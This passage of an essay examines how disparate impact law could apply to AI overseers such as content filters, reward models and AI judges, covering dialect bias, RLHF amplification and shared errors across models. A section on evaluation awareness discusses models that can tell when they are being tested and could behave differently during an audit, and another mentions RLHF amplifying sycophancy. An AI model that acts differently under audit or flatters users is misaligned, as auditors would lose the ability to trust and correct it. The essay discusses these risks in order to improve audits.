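Sorting the posts by author can reveal a disparity in false flags, but not in missed abuse. Suppose that members of each group wrote all the harmless posts about their own group and outsiders wrote all the abusive ones. The filter then flags 12.5% of the posts by group B's members and 5% of those by group A's, a disparity that an auditor can see by comparing flag rates instead of pass rates. But the missed abuse is counted in the outsiders' figures, so the filter could miss all 200 abusive posts about group B without changing the figures for group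 B's members.

An auditor needs to compare false flags across groups of authors, where possible, and misses across the groups targeted by abuse. The first comparison resembles an ordinary disparate impact claim in hiring, with the author in the place of the rejected applicant. The second has no close parallel in hiring. If an audit makes only the first comparison, an operator can pass it by raising the threshold for flagging until few innocent authors lose a post, which leaves more abuse up and harms the people it targets.

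## Whether the standard can be applied to reward models

Unlike a content filter, a reward model mostly scores answers that another machine wrote, and it has no applicants to reject. If its scores harm a protected group, the harm usually comes through the chatbot trained on them.

### How the scores train a chatbot

A reward model learns its scores from raters' choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry formula, gives each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks the first answer:

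P(answer 1 wins) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)]

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. The developer adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

A chatbot trained only to raise its scores could drift into odd text that happened to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe the standard goal, which is to maximise:

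average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The chatbot that does best on this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(r / β)

A small β therefore magnifies differences between scores. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which multiplies the differences by 10 to 100.

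### The practice, the selection and the person affected

A disparate impact analysis requires an auditor to identify a practice, a selection and the people whose outcomes differ. For a reward model, the practice could be the scoring itself or the whole process of training a chatbot on the scores. The selection is the choice of one answer over another. The people who could be harmed are the chatbot's later users and the people its answers describe, since the answers themselves have no race and aren't harmed by a low score.

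A reward model that favours stereotypes can harm the people being stereotyped. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to reflect a particular group's views was not enough to fix this.

A chatbot may learn from its reward model to avoid some users' dialect, or it may give some users worse answers because the reward model was worse at recognising good answers to their questions. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that suits the second problem. The reward model passes a test on each pair of answers if it gives the higher score to the one people preferred, and its results must be similar for every group. One of the paper's measures, called demographic parity, actually compares accuracy, because a "positive" result means agreeing with the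 human choice.

They trained reward models under this constraint and used them to choose answers to ambiguous questions that invite stereotyping. With Google's small Gemma 2 model, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 while accuracy barely changed. But this comparison was with the original language model, and a reward model trained without the constraint might also have reduced the bias.

Worse answers for one group are closer to unequal service than to a rejected job application. The EU's ban on indirect discrimination covers services, so it is a better legal analogy than Title VII.

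### How training can enlarge a small gap

Suppose a reward model scores an answer in mainstream English 0.2 higher than the same answer in African American Language (also called African American English). By the Bradley-Terry formula, the mainstream version wins 55% of the time and the other version 45%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule.

A developer then trains a chatbot on these scores with a penalty weight of 0.1. The chatbot starts out equally likely to write either version. Training multiplies the odds of the mainstream version by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The even split becomes about 88 to 12, and the ratio falls to 0.14.

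| Penalty weight (β) | Odds multiplied by | Mainstream English | African American Language | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 12% | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 485 million | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0 |

An auditor who examined only the reward model would miss most of this disparity. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained chatbot would meet the four-fifths rule only if the score gap were no larger than about 0.022, which corresponds to a preference of 50.6% to 49.4%.

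Even the reward model's passing result depends on what counts as a selection. The 55% is the predicted chance that a rater would choose the mainstream version. But the reward model scores that version higher every time, so if a developer generated both versions and kept the higher-scoring one, the other would never be selected and the ratio would be zero.

The example assumes that the two versions say the same thing, that the gap is 0.2 for every prompt, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible balance of score and drift. Its least realistic assumption is that the model starts out using both versions equally often, because chatbots already write mostly mainstream English. If 1% of a model's answers were in African American Language, the same training would cut that to about 0.14%. That is a drop of less than one percentage point, but it would make answers in the dialect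 about seven times as rare.

Some training methods also divide the scores by their standard deviation across several answers to the same prompt. If half the answers were in each dialect and nothing else affected the scores, the gap of 0.2 would become 2. If the answers also varied widely in quality, the rescaled gap would be much smaller.

The mechanism extends beyond dialect. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% another, a penalty weight of 0.1 leads the ideal chatbot to give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar mathematics to chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. If sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, stronger training makes them more common.

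A more accurate reward model wouldn't solve the problem. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the distortion remains even if the scores represent human preferences perfectly. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. They propose a different penalty that rewards variety, and in tests on two small models it brought the chatbot's choices 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences. Slocum and colleagues also separate the reward for variety from the penalty for drift. In theory their method can reproduce the raters' split exactly, but they found quality fell at settings close to that point.

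Experiments with images show how strong the effect can be. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) paired generated images of people from different racial groups with prompts that didn't mention race. They then adjusted the random noise from which the generator builds each image to raise the image's score. With two of the reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White after the adjustment. The generator itself didn't change, so the experiment is evidence of how raising the score can alter an image, but not of what a retrained generator would produce.

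### Reward models and African American Language

Research on how AI treats African American English began with finished language models. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and three co-authors showed models text in that dialect or in standard English and asked about the writer without mentioning race. The models linked the dialect with negative traits, less prestigious jobs and more criminal convictions, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. The same models gave overwhelmingly positive descriptions when asked directly about African Americans.

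This suggests that developers had suppressed open racism without removing the prejudice underneath. *Aligning to What?* (2025) notes that the models trained on human feedback seemed to have the strongest covert biases in that research. But those models differed in other ways too, so the feedback may not have been the cause. The problem has persisted in models later than those Hofmann tested. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found raised negative associations with the dialect in nine of ten models when the speaker was a neighbour, and in all ten when the speaker was a roommate.

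Mire and colleagues looked for the bias directly in reward models. They took 1,843 cases from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, each consisting of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Software translated all three into African American Language, using rules for grammar and pronunciation that speakers of the dialect had helped to check. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". They also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. The table shows the results for 17 reward models.

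| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers | Machine-translated | All 17 did worse in African American Language, by 4 points on average |
| Scoring the same text in both dialects | Machine-translated | All 17 scored mainstream English higher |
| Scoring the same text in both dialects | Human-written | 6 scored mainstream English higher, 9 scored African American Language higher, 2 showed no clear difference |
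| Scoring replies to a prompt in African American Language | Machine-translated | All 17 scored replies in mainstream English higher |

The loss of accuracy ranged from 1 to 7 points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Some of the mistakes could be dangerous. For the question about the iPhone PIN, one model preferred a refusal when the texts were in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that revealed the PIN after the texts were translated. Another model switched from an answer that urged a user to consult a doctor about blood test results to one that simply offered to interpret them.

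One likely cause is that the data used to train reward models contain little African American Language. However, the test doesn't quite match ordinary use, because Mire and colleagues translated the answers as well as the prompts. A chatbot would usually reply in mainstream English to a user who wrote in dialect.

The last test is closest to the worked example because it compares two versions of a reply to the same prompt. The average score gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations across models. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the mainstream version scored higher in roughly 63% to 80% of cases. At 63%, the ratio of the two versions' rates of scoring higher is 0.58, so even the model with the smallest gap would fail the four-fifths rule before any training enlarged the disparity.

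This result depends on the quality of the translations. Speakers of African American Language rated earlier output from the pronunciation rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but 3.0 for sounding natural, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward text. The human-written pairs avoid this problem, and on those pairs more models favoured African American Language than favoured mainstream English. But most of those texts were tweets, and the reward models scored them without a prompt, which isn't how developers use them. A fairer test would use replies that speakers of the dialect wrote to real prompts.

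### Score gaps that may not matter

Another way to test a reward model is to compare the average scores it gives to different groups' texts. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, did this with eight reward models. They collected 2,000 abstracts of research papers from each of eight academic fields and had the models score each abstract as the answer to a request to write one. Since experts had written all the abstracts, the average scores should have been similar. For every reward model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had a statistically significant difference in average score.

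Physicists and economists aren't protected groups, so this result isn't direct evidence about race or sex. The method also has a more general problem, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. A developer could add 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt without changing the model's predictions about which answer raters will prefer. Song and colleagues divided each gap by the model's average score to make the models comparable, but that average also depends on these arbitrary constants.

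In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored identical answers to prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. The answer scored higher with the prompt mentioning a white person 69% of the time, and with the prompt mentioning a man 74% of the time. The average gap was about 0.24 in both cases.

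Most of this apparent bias has no effect on a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Adding 0.24 to the score of every answer to the white prompt doesn't change their ranking. Answers also received a smaller bonus, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, when scored under the prompt for which the chatbot had written them. This bonus does affect training, because it encourages the chatbot to tailor its answers to a person's race or sex even when neither is relevant, as with cooking instructions. Such tailoring would be closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact.

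The same caution applies to part of *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), in which ten reward models scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in standard English and in African American English. Eight of the ten had significant gaps between the two dialects, but the gaps were small and their direction depended on the subject. On average, scores were higher for standard English in algorithm problems and for African American English in logic and planning. Because the dialect varied only in the question, these gaps may not change what a chatbot learns.

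An auditor should therefore compare answers to the same prompt, then test the chatbot before and after training. Demir and colleagues did both. They first trained a small model on conversations that didn't refer to people, then trained it further in five ways. Ordinary training made the model more helpful but left a larger gap between groups than the other four methods did on a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Models trained with those four methods scored about as well for helpfulness on prompts that didn't mention anyone.

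The version with the best ratings for open-ended answers swapped the words for race or sex in each answer to compare answers for the two groups under the same prompt. None of the methods fully prevented the bias from growing. Still, similar performance with a smaller disparity is what a plaintiff has to show at the third step of a disparate impact case. The experiment covered only explicit mentions of Black and white people and of women and men, so it doesn't show that the method would work for dialect.

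### Tracing the disparity to its cause

Title VII's requirement to identify the practice behind a disparity would be hard to meet for a chatbot, because its bias can come from several stages of development. Elle found differences between dialects at every stage the study examined:

- When software splits text into the pieces that a model reads, African American English needs more pieces per word.
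- All nine base models found the dialect harder to predict. The learning signals from the same problem in two dialects were less alike than those from two unrelated texts in standard English.
- Finished models lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on reasoning problems in the dialect, more than they lost when the problems contained typing errors or had been translated into another language.

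Feeding the models single characters instead of pieces of words didn't reliably narrow the accuracy gap. But Elle didn't train any models, so the study can't show how much each stage contributes to the final disparity.

Reward models can pick up biases from both the language model they are built on and the raters' choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model ranked versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one ranked versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Llama-based models generally favoured words about achievement, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, and this difference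 persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

Neither freedom nor love is a protected trait, but the finding means a developer can't remove every bias by choosing better raters. The raters' choices matter too. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested the effect of putting a short phrase identifying someone's race or gender before an answer. The resulting bias appeared in every type of model tested, which suggests the models had learned it from the preference data. Adding altered examples to the data helped correct it.

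Under an exception in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a court may treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. An auditor borrowing the standard could likewise judge the trained chatbot as a whole. The developer could then look for the cause by changing one component at a time, such as the base model, the raters or the penalty weight, and retraining.

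### Whether users want standard English

A developer might reply that a preference for mainstream English isn't bias, because users want it. There is some evidence that they do. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), chatbots that wrote in African American English did no better than those that wrote in standard English, even among people who spoke the dialect. Mire and colleagues report that speakers found such a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role. A machine imitating a dialect can seem like mockery, and many people who use the dialect with friends wouldn't expect it from a bank's help page.

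The evidence has limits. The participants judged other people's conversations instead of talking to the chatbots themselves. When the chatbots spoke aloud, users preferred an African American voice. A chatbot that imitates the dialect badly may also put off people who would like one that used it well.

Customers' tastes are also a weak defence in employment law. Venable's *Workplace Labor Update* (1994) reported that in *Bradley v. Pizzaco*, a pizza company failed to prove a business justification for its ban on beards. A 2023 ruling listed by Syfert describes that ban as "based on customer preference". But the pizza company's customers were judging how other people looked, whereas a chatbot's users are saying how they want a machine to talk to them. Giving speakers of African American Language replies in mainstream English is good service if they prefer such replies, but if the preference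 comes mainly from other raters, the defence looks much more like the pizza company's.

The developer also has an easy alternative, which is to let people choose. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) asked participants whether they would want a chatbot to always use one variety of English, match the way they spoke, or offer a setting they could change. A setting would work only if the chatbot could still write the dialect on request, and heavy training against the dialect might remove that ability.

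Some requests make the preferred dialect obvious. A songwriter who asks for another verse in African American Language doesn't want the chatbot to correct the grammar. Yet *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favoured standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in the dialect. Adjusting the models' internal activity while they ran shifted this preference more than prompt instructions did, so a developer may be able to reduce the problem without retraining.

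None of this excuses the reward model's lower accuracy on questions written in African American Language. Someone who asks about a blood test in African American Language may well want a reply in mainstream English, but they still want equally good advice. To justify the disparity, the developer would have to show that it couldn't train an equally useful reward model that recognised good answers to these users' questions more reliably.

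## What the standard misses when the overseer is an AI

Courts built disparate impact law by examining one employer's practice at a time. An audit that copies this approach can miss several problems with AI overseers. Many operators may run the same model, or different models that make the same mistakes. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, its developer can replace it overnight, and the auditor may be another AI with the same weaknesses. Human overseers have versions of all these problems, though not always to the same degree.

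### Mistakes that several platforms share

Suppose the same innocent posts appear on five platforms, and each platform wrongly removes 2% of them. If the platforms' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five remove a particular post is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If all five use the same model with the same settings, the chance is 2%.

| Out of 1,000 innocent posts | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
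|---|---:|---:|
| Removals by each platform | 20 | 20 |
| Removals by all the platforms, added together | 100 | 100 |
| Posts that at least one platform removes | 96 | 20 |
| Posts that all five platforms remove | almost none | 20 |

Each platform's own audit gives the same result whether the platforms share a model or use separate ones. A shared model concentrates the same number of mistakes on fewer people. This is usually worse for those people, because an author whose post stays up on even one platform can still reach an audience there. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about job applications, where a first acceptance is typically worth much more than a second.

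Philosophers have debated the problem mainly in relation to hiring, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) reviews that debate. Creel and Hellman (2022) warned about "algorithmic leviathans": if every firm uses the same algorithm, the people it rejects will be shut out everywhere. They object to this even when the excluded people don't belong to any particular social group, so a test that only compares groups would miss the harm.

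Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so employers who share an algorithm leave as many people unemployed as employers who use different ones. The runner-up at one firm may be the next firm's first choice. But they accept that the result changes if every firm takes anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Content filters work this way because a platform has no fixed number of posts to keep. Their reply therefore doesn't help much with moderation.

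Two economic models of hiring also lead to different conclusions about how much harm a shared algorithm does. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate in each individual case. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that the loss to overall welfare does not seem to be severe. Both concern firms competing for candidates, so neither result applies directly to platforms.

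Shared mistakes matter for misses too, especially when a developer layers several guard models. If three guards each miss 20% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, 0.8% of those requests get past all three. If they all miss the same requests, 20% get through, as many as with one guard.

### How similar the mistakes are

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Toups and colleagues studied three years of records from commercial AI services. In one test, services from Amazon, Google and Baidu classified the sentiment of the same texts, with error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. All three misclassified the same 6.5% of the texts, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

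Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

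Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used various language models to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. They point out that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models will agree about most things just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a formula that corrects for this:

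similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two filters each misjudge 2% of posts and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.1%, of posts. If half of each filter's mistakes are shared with the other, they agree on 98%. Agreement rises by only about two percentage points, but the similarity score rises from 0 to 0.49. Goel and colleagues refine the formula to account for each model's confidence and whether two wrong answers match. Across 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

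Some of this overlap may only reflect the difficulty of the questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used. When they allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the excess similarity disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the analysis will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. For one of the two datasets, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether difficulty or shared blind spots explained the overlap.

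An auditor should find out why every platform removed the same post, even if its author won't care, because the reason affects whether switching models would help. If the post is so ambiguous that people disagree about it, another model probably won't help. If the models learned the same prejudice from similar data, a model trained on different data might help.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems on text about 125 groups and found systematic differences in their thresholds for hate speech. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence calling the group "great people". Other systems seemed to give more weight to the sentence's positive tone.

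These differences show that moderation isn't yet a complete monoculture, but they don't show that the systems' mistakes are independent. A strict filter might remove everything a lenient one removes and much more. The two would often disagree, yet the strict filter would also remove every post that the lenient one wrongly removed.

### Disparities that only a joint audit can find

Shared mistakes can also affect one group more than others. Toups and colleagues had two AI models and two dermatologists classify 656 images of skin lesions as malignant or benign, and checked the answers against biopsies. For patients with the darkest skin, the two models were wrong on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their mistakes were independent, while for patients with the lightest skin, this happened 1.5 points less often than independence would imply.

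The dermatologists' mistakes overlapped even more than the models' did, but the overlap didn't vary significantly with skin tone. Two models and two doctors are too few to establish a general difference between AI and people, but the results do show that people share errors too, and that auditing one model at a time can miss a racial pattern. In an extreme case, five platforms could each wrongly remove 2% of each group's innocent posts, making independent mistakes on group A's posts but identical mistakes on group B's. Every platform would pass its own audit of error rates, but 2% of group B's innocent posts would be removed from all five.

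Employers shared selection methods long before AI. Duke Power used two standard aptitude tests that another employer also used, and a worker who did badly on them at one company would probably have done badly at the other. Software makes it easier to share a method on a large scale, and because models are similar, operators can end up with much the same method even when they deliberately choose different vendors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

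A joint audit would send the same labelled posts to every service, record how many services misjudged each post, and compare the share of posts that every service misjudged across groups. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) similarly treats the chance that several models fail together as a separate target. Hartmann and colleagues sent the same texts to five moderation services, so such audits are practical. Kim and colleagues note that these audits often need no new data, because benchmarks already put the same questions to many models. They add that New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring algorithms, but researchers have done little work on firms that share algorithms or on models that make the same errors.

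Deciding who should act on the results is harder. If every platform buys its filter from one vendor, that vendor is the obvious candidate. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may also be easier to find and remove when everyone relies on one algorithm. But if five companies separately build models that make the same mistakes, no single company's practice causes the exclusion. Toups and colleagues observe that a company often can't see other companies' decisions and has no incentive to act alone.

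The doctrine's third step doesn't solve this either. A platform could switch to a model that makes different mistakes, but the benefit would depend on what the other platforms were using, and a competitor could undo it by switching to the same model. Joint audits can extend the standard's first step to a whole industry, but assigning responsibility for the results needs a different rule. That rule would probably let a regulator collect matching data from several operators and require changes from a common supplier.

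### When realistic details change the result

A test of a single model can also go wrong by leaving out details the model would see in real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview the candidate. In simple tests, the models showed almost no bias.

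The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With these, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open-source model, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

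The gap was also hard to predict. It disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the description of one company's culture made little difference, so the models can't simply have been applying the words they were given.

These results come from hiring, and the models are old by late 2026, but an overseer could easily have the same problem. An operator might test a moderator on bare sentences, then use it with a long policy, a user's history and instructions to be strict. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that even a question's framing changes the social bias a test measures. An auditor should therefore use the operator's real prompts and settings, and vary them to check whether a good result holds.

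Asking the models for their reasons wouldn't have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex. Its reasoning never mentioned either trait. Human managers also give respectable reasons for biased decisions, sometimes sincerely. This is a strong argument for comparing outcomes, as disparate impact does, and it weakens procedures that rely on an operator's explanations.

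### Models that recognise a test

Some models can also tell that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The records covered conversations and software tasks. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best.

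Other studies looked inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represented test prompts differently from prompts in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models distinguished the two better. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements in which internal signs of recognition appeared in about 26% of the problems in one coding test and under 1% of real conversations.

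Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently during one, although they cite experiments in which changing the relevant activity inside a model also changed its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that different benchmarks may measure different kinds of awareness. This research doesn't establish that an AI moderator would hide a bias from a fairness audit. The worry applies mainly to large language models used as overseers, since a small classifier that scores one sentence at a time receives little information about where the sentence came from.

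People change their behaviour under observation too. A supervisor who knows that an inspector is listening may rate foreign-born staff more carefully. Researchers who study hiring discrimination avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious résumés that look like ordinary applications. An operator can similarly test an AI overseer by sending test items through the normal system in the same format as everything else.

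Disparate impact law has a further protection because it usually starts from real decisions. The officers in Boston relied on the police department's own test results, so they didn't need to ask whether the laboratory behaved differently during an audit. An auditor with access to an AI moderator's records could likewise rely on its real decisions. Artificial tests are still useful for finding the cause of a disparity, but it is risky to rely on them alone, as outside auditors often have to.

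### When the developer changes the model

Even a realistic audit describes only the system that existed on the day of the test. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications each and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. The racial bias reversed between the 2023 and 2024 models, with later models favouring Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The reversal also appeared within model families, so an employer could have reversed the bias just by accepting an upgrade.

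Replacing a filter partway through the year can make a disparity disappear from the annual report. Suppose an operator does this in July, and each group writes 10,000 innocent posts in each half of the year.

| Innocent posts wrongly removed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| January to June, old version | 100 | 300 |
| July to December, new version | 300 | 100 |
| Whole year | 400 | 400 |

The annual false-flag rate is 2% for both groups, although each version of the model was three times as likely to remove one group's innocent posts as the other's. Combining results from different years strengthened the officers' case in Boston, but an auditor of an AI overseer should calculate the results for each version first, because combining versions can hide a disparity.

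Changing the threshold can also widen or narrow a gap, as it did in Achara and Chhabra's audit. Changing the instructions can have the same effect. Karvonen and Marks found that interview rates could differ by up to 15 percentage points depending on the model, the details about the company and the wording of the warning against discrimination.

An update can also improve a system without helping the people it serves worst. Toups and colleagues report that Amazon's sentiment service cut its error rate on one dataset by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. The service corrected 78 mistakes on texts that the other two services also got wrong, but made 78 new mistakes on such texts. Across all the updates they studied, items that every other service had misjudged made up 27% of the errors available to correct but only about 10% of the improvement.

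Some biases persist through many updates. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested hate speech classifiers on sentences that were identical except for the group they attacked. Two models missed attacks on women more often than attacks on other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and the errors followed a pattern already documented in classifiers from 2021. High overall accuracy concealed the difference. An operator can't assume that either good or bad results from an old version still hold for a new one.

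Human overseers change too. Staff leave, managers issue new instructions, and reviewers decide differently when they are tired. But these changes rarely affect every decision at once, whereas a software update can. A new cutoff in a laboratory test, like the one in Boston, is an exception.

Changes to an AI overseer are much easier to audit than changes in human supervision, because an auditor can run the old and new versions on the same posts but can't have last year's supervisor repeat last year's decisions. If the two versions' verdicts differ on 1,000 of 100,000 posts, people need to label only those 1,000 to work out how the number of mistakes has changed for each group, because both versions make the same mistakes on the other 99,000.

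It therefore makes sense to extend the standard to include repeat audits. An operator could run one whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the threshold, and add recent posts so that the test covered new slang. The law would also need to stop operators from escaping a finding by releasing a new version, since Upstart replaced its lending model before the monitor had finished searching for a fairer one. One solution would be to presume that a disparity remains after an update until the operator's own test shows that it is gone.

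### AI systems as auditors

Repeated testing produces more verdicts than people can check, so operators have good reason to use another AI as the judge. But a judge tends to approve mistakes that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues used language models to mark other models' answers and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The effect was often larger when the judge and the other model came from the same company.

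Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that all of them gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

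These experiments used questions with known answers, not posts from different social groups, but the mechanism could easily hide a disparity. Suppose a filter removes 500 posts from group A and 700 from group B. In each group, 400 of the removed posts broke a rule and the rest did not. An AI auditor reviewing the removals recognises most of the mistakes about group A, but it misreads group B's dialect much as the filter does.

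| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Innocent posts written | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent posts the filter removes | 100 | 300 |
| Mistakes the AI auditor recognises | 80 | 90 |
| True false-flag rate | 1% | 3% |
| False-flag rate the auditor reports | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The auditor finds the groups almost equal, although an innocent post from group B is three times as likely to be removed. A panel of AI judges would help only if they made different mistakes.

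An AI judge can score well on a general benchmark and still be biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that capable reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but still preferred stereotypes about gender and occupation. Their overall scores didn't show this difference, so an operator would need to test its judge separately for each group and each kind of decision.

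Averages can also miss bias when one AI system relies on another's output. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under names that suggested different races and genders. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism sometimes varied with the name. When another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, the decisions shifted in both directions rather than consistently disadvantaging one group. If changing the name loses some candidates an interview and gains one for just as many others, the selection rates will match even though the name affected each of those decisions. An auditor can catch this by counting how many individual decisions change with the name, as well as comparing the groups' averages.

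People have similar weaknesses. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that human recruiters prefer candidates whose skills resemble their own, and the annotators who mislabelled tweets in African American English were human. But an operator can look for human reviewers with different knowledge, such as speakers of the dialect. Finding an AI with usefully different blind spots is harder if the most capable models are becoming more alike.

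A fairly small human-labelled sample can correct the audit in the example. The AI auditor upheld 420 of group A's removals and 610 of group B's. If people who know the dialect checked 100 randomly chosen cases from each set, they would expect to find about five innocent posts from group A and 34 from group B. Scaling up those figures and adding the mistakes the AI had already recognised gives the true false-flag rates, about 1% and 3%. The operator would have needed 200 human judgments instead of 1,200, but those judgments would be of little use if the reviewers misread the dialect too.

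## Who can prove a disparity, and with what data

The officers in Boston could prove a disparity because their employer had recorded both their race and their test results. People judged by an AI overseer rarely have such records. Robin Pocornie, a student in Amsterdam, brought a discrimination case without them, and the outcome depended on how much she had to show before her university had to produce its own data.

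### Robin Pocornie's exams

Pocornie was taking a master's degree in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020–21, when the university held most exams online because of the pandemic. Students had to install Proctorio, a program meant to prevent cheating. Before showing the questions, it ran a face detection algorithm on their webcam images to check that someone was there. Pocornie, who is Black, said it often failed to find her and gave messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". It also shut her out during exams several times, and she had to log in again.

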